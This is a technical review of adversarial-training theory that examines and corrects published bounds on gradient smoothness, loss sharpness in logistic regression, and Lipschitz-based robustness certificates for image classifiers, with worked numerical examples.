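To prove the inequality for the loss, let x₁ and x₂ be the worst inputs for θ₁ and θ₂, and suppose that θ₁ has the larger adversarial loss. The difference to bound is L(θ₁, x₁) − L(θ₂, x₂). Since x₂ is the worst input for θ₂, replacing it with x₁ cannot increase the second loss, so the difference is at most L(θ₁, x₁) − L(θ₂, x₁). Both terms now use the same input, so this is at most K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. If θ₂ has the larger loss, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

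For the gradient, Danskin's theorem replaces ∇L_ε(θ₁) with ∇_θL(θ₁, x₁) and ∇L_ε(θ₂) with ∇_θL(θ₂, x₂). Going from one to the other takes two moves:

1. Change the parameters from θ₁ to θ₂ while keeping the input x₁. The gradient changes by at most C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.
2. Change the input from x₁ to x₂ while keeping the parameters θ₂. The gradient changes by at most D‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Both inputs lie within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart. Adding the two changes gives the bound for one example, and the bound still holds after averaging over the dataset. At a corner, it also holds for any weighted average of the tied gradients.

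As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the term C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ vanishes but 2εD remains. The bound therefore allows the gradient of the adversarial loss to jump by up to 2εD, even though the loss itself has the same Lipschitz constant as the clean loss. Liu and colleagues call such jumps gradient scattering.

In the one-weight model with x = 1 and label −1, the jump is as large as the bound 2εD allows. At a budget of 0.6, the slope changes from 0.2 to 0.8 at w = 0, a jump of 0.6. D is 1/2 near that point, so 2εD is also 0.6. With many inputs, the bound can be very loose. Under an L∞ attack, the distance between x₁ and x₂ reaches 2ε as soon as one pixel flips from one limit to the other. D must allow for all the pixels changing at once, so a single flip usually causes a jump much smaller than 2εD.

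According to Liu and colleagues, the parameter gradient is discontinuous at a point if arbitrarily small parameter changes there can move the worst input by more than some fixed distance, and if different inputs give different parameter gradients.

A ReLU network does not satisfy the assumptions, because even its clean loss has corners, where the gradient jumps. Liu and colleagues therefore add constants to both gradient assumptions to account for the largest gradient jumps that ReLU causes as the parameters or the input change. These constants also appear in the bound, but the term 2εD is unchanged.

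### Do gradients have to stay large?

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 2 concerns stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The estimate must be correct on average and have a bounded variance σ². Training runs for T steps with a fixed step size of 1/(C√T). For large T and any γ ≥ 2, the theorem bounds the probability of a large gradient along the run:

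P(‖∇L_ε(θₜ)‖ > γεD) < 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4)

The theorem gives an upper bound on how often large gradients occur, and it would hold even if large gradients never occurred. It therefore does not show that gradients do not vanish in adversarial training, as the paper claims. In the one-weight model with a budget of 0.6, the gradient jumps at w = 0, but training can keep making w more negative, and both the loss and the gradient then approach zero.

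The proof uses Proposition 2 to bound how much the loss can rise in one step, then sums this bound over all steps. Let G be the norm of the full gradient at a step. Over a long run, the average of ½G² − 2εDG cannot be positive. This expression is positive only if G exceeds 4εD, and its minimum is −2ε²D², at G = 2εD. Steps with very large gradients must therefore be rare enough for the other steps to offset them.

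The last line of the proof contains an algebra mistake. The preceding inequality rearranges to 4/(γ − 2)², not to the printed formula.

| γ | Printed bound | Bound from correct algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.063 |

A probability is never above 1, so the printed bound is uninformative at γ = 2, and the corrected one is uninformative until γ exceeds 4.

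A more serious problem is that an earlier step replaces the expected norm of the batch gradient with the norm of the full gradient, as an approximation, in the upper bound on how much the loss can rise. By Jensen's inequality, the expected norm of a random vector is at least the norm of its mean, so the replacement can lower the upper bound, which makes the step invalid. The approximation is least accurate late in training, when the gradients of individual examples can cancel on average while each is still large.

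The proof can be repaired, because the expected norm is at most G + σ. Carrying the extra σ through gives

P(‖∇L_ε(θₜ)‖ > γεD) ≤ 4(1 + σ/(εD))/(γ − 2)²

If σ is 8 times εD, this bound is informative only for γ above 8. Liu and colleagues wrote that the probability of exceeding a fixed gradient size increases quadratically with the budget, but this describes their bound, not the probability itself. For small budgets, the repaired bound increases linearly because the noise term dominates.

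Large gradients persist when the minimum lies at a corner of the loss. In the one-weight model with a budget of 1.2, the lowest loss is at w = 0, where the slope is −0.1 on one side and 1.1 on the other. Gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps stepping across zero, and the gradient does not shrink as w approaches zero. The gradient of a smooth loss, by contrast, must approach zero near a minimum.

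### Gradients and attacks during training

Liu and colleagues measured gradient norms while training ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets from 0 to 8/255. In the first 2,000 updates, a larger budget led to smaller gradients. The parameters also moved away from their starting point more slowly, and the error on adversarial training examples fell more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, a larger budget led to larger gradients, and the gradient was almost zero without an attack. They saw the same pattern in a smaller network on MNIST.

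Small early gradients fit the linear theory, in which an attack on a model with small weights cancels part of the input. ReLU networks can also get stuck in a way linear models cannot. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for every training example, no gradient reaches the earlier layers, and the later layers produce the same output for all of those examples. Adversarial training favors inactive units because no perturbation can affect them. Liu and colleagues found that whole layers tend to become inactive when the network is narrow and the perturbation budget is large.

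The gradients late in training are weaker evidence for corners in the loss. Theorem 2 is about the full gradient, but the experiment recorded gradients on small batches. These stay large if the network has not fitted all its adversarial examples, even when the loss is smooth. Liu and colleagues observed that the training loss covered a smaller range when the budget was larger, which suggests that it also ended higher. Measuring the gradient over the whole training set would separate the two explanations. If it were close to zero, the large gradients on small batches would come from examples whose gradients point in different directions.

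In a different experiment, Liu and colleagues tested directly whether attacks change abruptly. They moved the trained parameters by the same distance in two opposite directions, ran PGD on both resulting models, and computed the cosine similarity of the two perturbations of each training image, where 1 means that the perturbations point the same way. When the parameters moved along a random direction, the similarity stayed very high and the error under attack did not change. When they moved along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, the similarity was much lower and the error rose steeply.

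PGD starts from a random point, so two runs can differ even on the same model. The random direction controls for this, and its high similarity shows that the random starts were not responsible. If every entry of the perturbations is +ε or −ε, the cosine similarity is 1 minus twice the fraction of entries that changed sign, so a similarity of 0.6 would mean that a fifth of them did. Each sign change can add a small jump to the gradient.

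However, the experiment does not show that the worst perturbation is discontinuous, because a perturbation that changed quickly but smoothly would also differ between two models a finite distance apart. If there were a jump, the difference would persist as the distance between the models shrank to zero. Measuring this would require an attack precise enough to return the same maximum every time.

### When the worst perturbation moves smoothly

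Kanai and colleagues objected to the theory on similar grounds. Proposition 2 allows a jump of up to 2εD, but a function can satisfy this bound without jumping at all. The last step of the proof uses only the assumption that x₁ and x₂ lie within the budget, although they may be close together because both are worst-case inputs for nearly the same model.

Their Lemma 1 shows that if the worst input moves by at most R per unit change in the parameters, then D‖x₁ − x₂‖ is at most RD‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The constant 2εD then disappears, and the adversarial loss is smooth with constant C + RD.

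For linear classifiers, Lemmas 2 and 3 show that R is ε/r under L2 attacks if ‖w‖₂ is at least r, and zero under L∞ attacks if no weight changes sign. Lemma 1 then gives the smoothness constants stated earlier for logistic regression. Where a weight changes sign, the worst input under L∞ attacks jumps, and Kanai and colleagues conclude that the gradient is not Lipschitz there either. Their proof again relies on an upper bound of 2ε, the kind of argument they criticize. The explicit formula for logistic regression still confirms their conclusion, because it gives a gradient jump of 2εs.

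For networks, they used the implicit function theorem, which says when the solution of an equation changes smoothly with its parameters. Lemma 4 covers worst inputs strictly inside the budget. At such a maximum x′, the input gradient is zero. When θ changes slightly, x′ must move so that it stays zero. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the input, and M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives in input and parameters, this requires

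H · (change in x′) + M · (change in θ) = 0

so x′ moves by −H⁻¹M times the change in θ. The size of M is at most D. If the loss curves downward in every input direction with strength at least c > 0, the size of H⁻¹ is at most 1/c. The worst input then moves at a rate of at most D/c, and by Lemma 1 the adversarial loss is smooth near θ with constant C + D²/c.

These conditions exclude ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. Such a network is piecewise linear in the input, and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss never curves downward within a piece. A maximum inside the budget would have to be on a boundary between pieces, where H does not exist, or in a flat region, where c is zero.

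Kanai and colleagues illustrated the lemma with a single unit that uses swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU equal to u/(1 + e^(−u)). Their input is (−1, 1), labeled +1, with an L∞ budget of 0.6. For θ = (1.2, −1.2), the attacker can set u = θ·x′ to any value from −3.84 to −0.96, which includes −1.28, where swish is lowest. As long as the attacker can reach that value, the worst loss is 0.842 whatever the parameters are, so the parameter gradient is zero and the adversarial loss is smooth. This reason is simpler than Lemma 4. The loss depends on the input only through u, so it has no curvature perpendicular to θ, and c is zero. Infinitely many perturbations tie in this region, but the gradient does not jump because they all give the same gradient.

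### L2 and L∞ attacks on a network

Most attacks use the whole budget, so the worst input is on the boundary of the allowed region, where the input gradient need not be zero. Lemma 5 handles L2 attacks by adding the constraint to the equation with a Lagrange multiplier μ. At the maximum, the input gradient points straight out of the L2 ball, and μ is its length. The argument then proceeds as before, with H replaced by the bordered Hessian, a larger matrix that also contains the curvature and direction of the ball's surface. If the smallest singular value of this matrix is at least c, the worst input again moves at a rate of at most D/c, and the adversarial loss is locally smooth with constant C + D²/c.

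The argument does not carry over to L∞ attacks, because the surface of the L∞ box has edges and corners, where the L∞ norm has no second derivative. A simpler argument applies when the only worst input is at a corner of the box and no entry of the input gradient is zero there. The same corner then remains the worst input for all nearby parameters, so the adversarial loss is locally smooth with constant C. If an entry of the input gradient reaches zero, the worst input can slide away from the corner or jump to another one.

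### Can a flatter loss in the input be less smooth in the parameters?

Many defenses try to flatten the loss around each input so that perturbations have less effect. Kanai and colleagues point out that if flattening makes the second derivatives with respect to the input smaller, c shrinks, and the smoothness constant grows because c is the denominator of D²/c. They suggest that this may be why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training even where the adversarial loss is smooth.

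For a maximum inside the budget, the argument is straightforward as long as D stays the same. A flat-topped maximum can shift a long way when the parameters change a little. On the boundary of an L2 ball, c belongs to the bordered Hessian, and flattening can have either effect. The worst input can only slide along the surface, at a rate of at most

D/(μ/ε − λ)

where λ is the largest curvature of the loss along the surface. Flattening that shrinks the input gradient μ makes the denominator smaller and lets the worst input move faster. Flattening that reduces a positive λ makes the denominator larger and slows it down.

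D may change too. Logistic regression shows the combined effect, since the turning of an L2 attack adds exactly sε/‖w‖₂ to the curvature in the parameters, and the input gradient has length s‖w‖₂. For x = (2, 1), y = 1 and an L2 budget of 0.5:

| Weights w | Input gradient at the worst input | Curvature added by turning |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.063 | 1.57 |
| (1, 1) | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| (3, 3) | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

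The loss is flatter in the input at both (0.1, 0.1) and (3, 3) than at (1, 1). With small weights, the score hardly depends on the input and the attack changes direction easily, so the added curvature is large. With large weights, the model is confident even under attack, and the small logistic weight s flattens the loss in both the input and the parameters. The trade-off that Kanai and colleagues describe therefore applies when the loss is flat because the model ignores its inputs, but not when it is flat because the model classifies them confidently.

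Lemmas 4 and 5 also apply only near a given θ, and only while the attack follows the same local maximum. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that a network's loss can have several maxima within the budget, and that the attack may use a different one after each update. Each maximum may move smoothly, but when a different one becomes the highest, the worst input jumps to it and the adversarial loss has a corner, even under L2 attacks. The condition on c can also fail as the parameters change, for instance when a maximum flattens out and disappears.

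In practice, the perturbation comes from PGD, which may not find the global maximum of the loss. Kanai and colleagues conjecture that training with L∞ PGD does not have a globally Lipschitz gradient because of the projection back into the budget. For an L∞ budget, that projection is clipping, which is continuous, but each PGD step also uses the sign function, which is discontinuous. When an entry of the input gradient passes through zero, the step for that pixel can jump from −α to +α. A tiny change in the parameters can therefore make PGD return a very different perturbation, even when the true worst perturbation barely changes.

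## Which assumptions about the logistic loss do the sharpness theorems need?

According to two theorems, a larger perturbation budget makes the logistic regression loss sharper in the parameters. Liu and colleagues keep the weights fixed and raise the budget, while Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, compare models trained with different budgets. Both proofs rely on an assumption that changes the result, and the exact loss shows which part of each conclusion is true.

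### Why the margin must be positive

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 3 assumes that the dual norm of w is 1, so the adversarial loss of an example becomes

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε))

They then differentiate with respect to w and treat ε as a constant. The Hessian is the average over the dataset of

s(1 − s)·xxᵀ

where s is the logistic weight at the margin y w·x − ε. The inputs do not depend on the budget, so ε matters only through s(1 − s). If this factor rises for every example, the curvature rises in every direction, and so do the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

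As ε grows, s(1 − s) changes at the rate s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). This rate is positive only when s is below one half, that is, when the robust margin is positive. The theorem therefore assumes that the data are linearly separable under some budget ε̂ and covers only budgets up to ε̂.

Separability means that some w classifies every example correctly under attack. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that y w·x ≥ ε̂ holds at the particular w where the Hessian is computed. For example, a single input x = 2 with label +1 is separable under a budget of 1, but at w = −1 the second derivative in the theorem falls from 0.42 to 0.18 as ε goes from 0 to 1. The theorem thus applies only to weights that classify the data robustly.

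### What fixing the norm removes

Liu and colleagues fix the norm of w "without loss of generality" because the norm does not affect the predicted class, but it does affect the loss and its derivatives. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss in every direction, including directions that change the norm. If the norm were really fixed, training could not move w in those directions.

Unlike the exact Hessian, the fixed-norm version uses the clean input instead of the adversarial example, which usually overstates the curvature of a correctly classified example. It also leaves out the curvature that arises because the worst perturbation changes direction when w does. Omitting this term understates the curvature.

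With one weight there is no turning, which isolates the effect of the other change. Let x = 2, y = 1 and w = 1. For positive w the exact loss is log(1 + exp(−(2 − ε)w)), and its second derivative is (2 − ε)²s(1 − s). The fixed-norm second derivative is 4s(1 − s).

| Budget ε | Robust margin | s(1 − s) | Exact second derivative | Fixed-norm second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
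| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.00 |

The attack raises s(1 − s) but also shrinks the input that multiplies it. At ε = 2 the attacker can move the input to zero, so the loss is log 2 for every positive weight and has no curvature. The fixed-norm formula, however, gives its largest value at ε = 2.

The exact curvature can also rise with the budget. For any number of weights and any attack norm, the curvature along w is m²s(1 − s)/‖w‖₂², where m is the robust margin. The numerator peaks at a margin of about 2.4, so a larger budget raises the curvature while m stays above 2.4 and lowers it while m is between 2.4 and 0. At w = 3 in the same example, a budget of 1 reduces the margin from 6 to 3 and raises the curvature from 0.010 to 0.045.

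Fixing the norm can rule out such confident models. Under L∞ attacks, the dual norm is L1. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a weight vector with ‖w‖₁ = 1 gives scores between −1 and 1, so the logistic weight of an example never falls below about 0.27. In a trained model with large weights, the logistic weight can be close to zero.

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, analyzed the exact loss for L2 attacks without fixing the norm. For the logistic loss, their Lemma 2 limits the largest eigenvalue at any nonzero w to at most

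ε/‖w‖₂ + ¼(‖x‖₂ + ε)²

This bound grows with ε, but the curvature does not necessarily grow. In the one-weight example, the bound rises from 1 to 3.25 as ε goes from 0 to 1, while the second derivative falls from 0.42 to 0.20. The bound allows for an attack that lengthens the input, but an attack on a correctly classified example shortens it at first. The smoothness constants of Kanai and colleagues are also upper bounds, so they do not show that the loss gets sharper.

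### Directions in which the curvature does rise

Part of Liu and colleagues' conclusion holds for the exact loss. The relevant directions h are those that leave the dual norm of w unchanged to first order. For L2 attacks, these are the directions perpendicular to w. For L∞ attacks, they are the directions in which the total increase in some weights' absolute values equals the total decrease in the others'.

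The vector v in the exact gradient is −yx + εu, where u is the gradient of the dual norm. In such a direction u·h = 0, so v·h is simply −y x·h, and the attack no longer shortens the relevant part of the input. The exact curvature of one example along a unit vector h is

s(1 − s)(x·h)² + sε·hᵀ∇²‖w‖h

The first term, the fixed-norm curvature, rises with ε as long as the robust margin is positive. The second term is never negative, and it rises with ε at any margin because s does. Since u depends only on w, the same directions apply to every example, and the result also holds for the average loss. A model with d weights has d − 1 independent directions of this kind, so a model with one weight has none, which is why the curvature could fall in the table above.

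The earlier example with x = (2, 1), y = 1, w = (1, 1) and an L∞ attack shows both behaviors. Moving w in the direction (1, −1) leaves ‖w‖₁ unchanged.

| Budget ε | Curvature along w | Curvature along (1, −1) | Largest eigenvalue, exact | Largest eigenvalue, fixed norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.023 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.052 | 0.262 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.197 | 0.983 |

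The curvature along (1, −1) more than quadruples, but the largest eigenvalue ends lower than it started. The value in the last column, computed with ε‖w‖₁ held constant as in the theorem, also more than quadruples. Sharpness refers to the largest eigenvalue, so the result for norm-preserving directions does not establish whether sharpness increases.

Liu and colleagues add that their conclusion should hold in practice if the model correctly classifies the overwhelming majority of examples under attack. This condition is not always enough, because confident examples contribute very little curvature. Suppose an L∞ attack leaves 99 examples with a robust margin of 8 and one with a margin of −1, and all 100 inputs have the same component along h. As the margins fall, s(1 − s) rises at a total rate of 0.033 per unit of margin for the 99 examples and falls at a rate of 0.091 for the last one. The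 curvature along h therefore decreases, even though the model classifies 99% of the examples correctly under attack.

### A zero gradient at every data point

Yamada and colleagues criticized Liu and colleagues for approximating the loss and for comparing different inputs in a single model. Their own Theorem 1 keeps the exact loss for L2 attacks and compares the optimal weights for different budgets. It assumes that the gradient is zero separately for each data point. The gradient of one example is

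s·(−yx + εw/‖w‖₂)

The logistic weight s is positive for any finite w, so the vector in brackets must be zero. This gives their optimality condition:

w/‖w‖₂ = yx/ε

Substituting the condition into the exact Hessian leaves

ε/(2‖w‖₂) · (I − wwᵀ/‖w‖₂²)

where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalue is zero along w and ε/(2‖w‖₂) in every perpendicular direction. If two models have weights of the same norm, the one with the larger budget has the larger eigenvalue. Yamada and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with a larger budget gives a sharper loss.

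Taking the norm of both sides of the condition reveals a problem. The left side has norm 1 and the right side has norm ‖x‖₂/ε, so every input must satisfy

‖x‖₂ = ε

If every input has length 0.5, the condition can hold at ε = 0.5 but not at ε = 1. The theorem compares two different budgets, but no dataset can satisfy the condition at both.

Even for one budget, the condition allows only one data point, possibly along with its mirror image under the opposite label, because all examples share the same w and so yx must be the same vector for each of them. The attacker can move that point exactly to zero, where the model's score is zero. The robust margin is then zero, which gives the factor of one half in the Hessian. The adversarial loss is log 2, no better than that of a model with all weights at zero.

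The step that equates the two weight norms also needs justification. Yamada and colleagues attribute it to filter normalization, a method for plotting the loss around a trained model. The method rescales a random direction to the size of the weights, which changes the plot's horizontal axis but not the weights. On that axis, the curvature from the Hessian above is ε‖w‖₂/2, which increases with the weight norm instead of decreasing.

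### When the data have no best weights

The condition also fails on data that a linear model can classify robustly. If some w gives every example a positive robust margin, scaling w up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so there is no minimum at which to compute a Hessian.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, identify the threshold as γ, the smallest clean margin in the dataset, maximized over all w with a dual norm of 1. No finite minimizer exists when the budget is below γ, and a unique one exists when it is above γ. Their proof uses the exponential loss e^(−m), and they write that their analysis extends to the logistic loss.

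Feng and Paudice prove that, for L∞ attacks below the threshold and any constant step size, the component of the weights along the most robust direction grows at least logarithmically with the number of steps. Convergence is so slow that the experiments in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) train adversarial logistic regression for up to 10 million passes through the data. The weights of such a model are still growing when training stops. As they grow, s approaches zero for every example, and so does the curvature at every budget below the threshold.

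The result of comparing two such snapshots depends on what they have in common. In the one-weight model with x = 2, the second derivative is still (2 − ε)²s(1 − s), and three reasonable comparisons give three different answers.

| What the two models share | Second derivative at ε = 0 | Second derivative at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, w = 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0066 |
| Training time, t = 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
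| Adversarial loss, 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.010 |

With the same weights, the attack reduces the margin from 10 to 5 and makes the loss much sharper. If the adversarial loss is held equal instead, s is also equal, so the sharpness differs only through the factor (2 − ε)², and the model without an attack is four times as sharp.

Training time here means the step size times the number of steps, for very small steps from w = 0. The margin m then satisfies

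m + e^m = (2 − ε)²t + 1

Late in training, s is therefore about 1/((2 − ε)²t), and multiplying it by (2 − ε)² gives a second derivative of about 1/t for any budget below 2. The attack reduces the input factor, but it also slows the growth of the margin by just enough to cancel the effect on the second derivative.

### When finite best weights exist

Overlapping classes do have finite minimizers, so they allow the comparison that Yamada and colleagues intended. Suppose every input is (1, 0), with 90% of the labels +1 and 10% −1, and the attack is L2. The second weight only increases ‖w‖₂, so it is zero at the optimum. With no attack it has no effect, and the table takes it as zero there too. For a positive first weight, the average loss is

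0.9·log(1 + exp(−(1 − ε)w₁)) + 0.1·log(1 + exp((1 + ε)w₁))

| Budget ε | Best w₁ | Curvature along w | Curvature across w, from turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.90 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.078 | 0.591 |

As the budget ε grows, the largest eigenvalue falls from 0.090 to 0.071, then rises to 0.591 at ε = 0.7. The sharp rise comes from the mechanism in Yamada and colleagues' formula, ε/(2‖w‖₂). The best w shrinks as ε grows, so the worst perturbation turns more easily when w changes direction. At ε = 0.7 the formula gives 0.61, close to the true 0.591, because the average logistic weight is 0.48. At ε = 0.4 it gives 0.105 instead of 0.066, because the average logistic weight is 0.31. At ε = 0.8 the best w is zero, and training yields a constant classifier.

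A measurement with fixed adversarial examples would miss this rise. It records only the curvature along w in this example, which never exceeds 0.090.

### Measured eigenvalues on MNIST

Yamada and colleagues tested their theorem by training logistic regression to separate MNIST 0s from 1s, with PGD budgets of up to 1 in L2 and 0.3 in L∞. The three largest Hessian eigenvalues increased nearly linearly with ε for both types of attack, though the plots covered the full L2 range but L∞ budgets only up to about 16/255. The norm of the weights changed little between budgets, so the experiment did not need the theorem's equal-norm step.

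Other results show that these models were far from the theorem's optimum. At the largest L2 budget, the model classified 99.49% of the training images correctly under attack. Nearly all robust margins were therefore positive, but at the theorem's optimum they are all zero. If the images' L2 norms had been only as large as the budget, the attacker could have set every pixel to zero.

The exact Hessian could also explain the increase. When the weight norm is about the same at every budget, a larger ε lowers each robust margin and raises s, much as in the equal-weight comparison above. For L2 attacks, the perturbation also turns as the weights change, which adds curvature that grows with ε. The measurements therefore support only the narrower claim that sharpness rose with the budget on this easy task, for the budgets plotted and with weights of similar size. Linearity alone does not confirm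 the theorem's formula, which also predicts that all but one of the eigenvalues are equal.

The extra sharpness also did not come with overfitting. Yamada and colleagues report that the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) grew in absolute value but was mostly negative, meaning that the models usually did slightly better on test images. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy under attack was 95.40% on training images and 96.64% on test images. They attribute the higher test accuracy to early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the best test accuracy under attack.

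### Random noise as a control

A second theorem in the paper concerns training on random noise, with each pixel shifted by an independent amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. As the gradient at each data point approaches zero, so do all the Hessian's eigenvalues. Shortly before that limit, the Hessian is approximately

s(1 − s)·(average of xxᵀ + (ε²/3)·I)

if s is the same for every example and does not depend on the noise. At ε = 16/255, the added term ε²/3 is only 0.0013.

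Yamada and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adversarial noise sharpens the loss much more than random noise, but the theorems describe different limits. In the random-noise theorem the weights grow without bound, while the adversarial theorem assumes finite weights and a robust margin of zero. On robustly separable data, adversarial training also makes the weights grow without bound and the eigenvalues approach zero.

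The experiments are better evidence that adversarial training sharpens the loss landscape. In plots around the trained models, the loss was much sharper after adversarial training than after training with random noise of the same budget. Training accuracy with random L2 noise was 99.88% or 99.89% at every budget.

Much of the difference comes from how far each perturbation moves the margin. An L∞ attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁. Uniform noise changes the margin by zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3. If all 784 weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is 28 times ‖w‖₂, and the attack's effect is about 48 standard deviations of the noise. The attack's effect is so much larger because its pixel changes all lower the margin, while random changes to many pixels mostly cancel.

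Feng and Paudice ran a similar control on a convolutional network. With small random perturbations at each training step, sharpness evolved much as it did in ordinary training. In both studies, then, merely changing the inputs did not reproduce the effect of an attack. The direction of that effect differed between the studies, since sharpness in Feng and Paudice's adversarially trained networks tended to decrease after an initial rise.

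### Generalization gaps in ResNet18

Yamada and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with the same L∞ budget in training and testing, and the gap in percentage points.

| Budget ε | CIFAR-10 training accuracy | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 gap | SVHN gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.00% | 93.89% | 5.11 | 3.87 |
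| 4/255 | 81.90% | 69.73% | 12.17 | 10.01 |
| 8/255 | 63.81% | 50.98% | 12.83 | 19.14 |
| 12/255 | 50.83% | 36.69% | 14.14 | 27.65 |
| 16/255 | 47.56% | 25.61% | 21.95 | 31.34 |

As the budget grew, the gap widened on both datasets, and plots of the loss around the trained networks became sharper. These plots recompute the attack at each point, so they include the curvature that fixed adversarial examples leave out. They also use filter normalization, so larger weights can make a plot look sharper.

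Neither theorem covers these networks, but in the experiments larger budgets did come with both sharper plots and larger gaps. This does not show that sharpness caused the gaps, because a larger budget also makes the training task harder and the test attack stronger, and Yamada and colleagues did not vary sharpness while holding the budget fixed.

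## How does a Lipschitz bound on the loss translate into robustness?

A bound on how fast the loss changes with the input helps protect a model from attack because it limits how much any small perturbation can increase the loss. Low sharpness does not by itself provide this protection, since sharpness describes how the loss changes with the parameters.

### The basic bound and the log 2 test

Suppose that the loss on an example changes by at most B per unit change in the input, measured in the norm that limits the attack. A perturbation of size at most ε can then raise the loss by at most Bε:

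adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + Bε

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, state the link between a Lipschitz bound on the loss and robustness as a lemma. The lemma follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant and holds for any attack method.

For cross-entropy, the bound can also guarantee a correct prediction. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the true class, so a loss below log 2, or about 0.693, means that p is above one half and no other class can have a higher probability. If the clean loss plus Bε is below log 2, no perturbation within the budget ε can make the model misclassify the example. With a clean loss of 0.1 and B = 2, for instance, the prediction stays correct for any budget below about 0.297.

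An example that fails this test may still be safe. With three classes, a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each is correct, but its loss is 0.916, which is above log 2. With two classes, log 2 is the loss at the decision boundary, so a safe example fails the test only when Bε overestimates the rise in the loss.

### The slope at a point, within the budget and everywhere

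Whether Bε is a valid bound, and how much it overestimates the increase in loss, depends on how B is chosen. The dual norm of the input gradient at x measures the slope only at x, so if B is set to this value, the loss can rise by more than Bε. The largest value of that norm within the perturbation budget gives a valid bound for that example and budget. The global Lipschitz constant, which is the largest slope at any input, gives a valid bound for every example and budget, but it can be far larger than any slope within the budget around x.

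All three are easy to compute for logistic regression. Take an example with margin 6, weights with ‖w‖₁ = 10 and an L∞ budget of 0.5. The clean loss is 0.0025. The attack lowers the margin by 0.5 × 10 = 5, to 1, so the true adversarial loss is 0.313. The prediction stays correct for every budget below 0.6.

| Slope used for B | B | Clean loss + 0.5B | Budget at which the sum reaches log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
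| Gradient at x | 0.025 | 0.015 | 27.9 |
| Largest gradient within the budget | 2.69 | 1.35 | 0.43 |
| Global constant | 10 | 5.00 | 0.069 |

The gradient at x is tiny because the model is confident and the loss is nearly flat there. Judging by this gradient alone, the prediction would seem safe for perturbation budgets up to 27.9, over 40 times the true limit. A small input gradient at a data point is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

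Neither valid bound certifies the prediction at a budget of 0.5. The global bound uses a slope of 10 along the whole attack path, but the loss approaches that slope only when the model is badly wrong. The local bound uses a slope of 2.69, which the attack reaches only at the end of its path; the average slope along the path is 0.62. A bound on the margin gives the true robust margin, 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, because the margin falls by exactly 10 per unit of budget.

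### Why bounds on scores are tighter

The logistic loss of a correct prediction lies between 0 and log 2, or about 0.693. However confident the model is, the loss can rise by no more than 0.693 before the test fails, so the test never certifies a perturbation budget above 0.693/B. Raising the margin from 6 to 60 with the same weights makes the prediction safe against attacks ten times as large, but it lowers the loss by only 0.0025.

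For any linear model, the margin bound certifies budgets up to m/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the dual norm. The loss test with the global constant certifies at most half as much, because the slope of the loss never exceeds one half as the margin falls from m to zero, so the loss rises by at most m/2. In the example, the loss test certifies about a ninth of the true limit.

*Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) bounds the sensitivity of the loss by the Lipschitz constant of the loss function times that of the model. This product can overestimate the sensitivity because the loss function and the model may be steepest at different inputs.

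A bound on scores avoids the loss function altogether. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, compare the score f_c of the predicted class with the score f_j of each other class. To change the prediction to j, an attack must close the gap f_c(x) − f_j(x). The gap shrinks at a rate of at most ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖, again in the dual norm. If G_j(R) is the largest value of this rate within distance R of x, the prediction cannot change for perturbations smaller than

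max over R of min{ R, smallest over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j(R) }

R appears twice in the formula because the rate is known only within radius R, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond it. Increasing R raises this cap but may also raise G_j(R). For a linear classifier, the rate is the same everywhere, and the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary.

Using the difference of the two gradients also gives a tighter bound when both scores move together. If the gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), each has an L2 norm of about 10, so adding the norms gives a bound of about 20 on how fast the gap can close. The difference is (0, 2), so the true maximum rate is 2.

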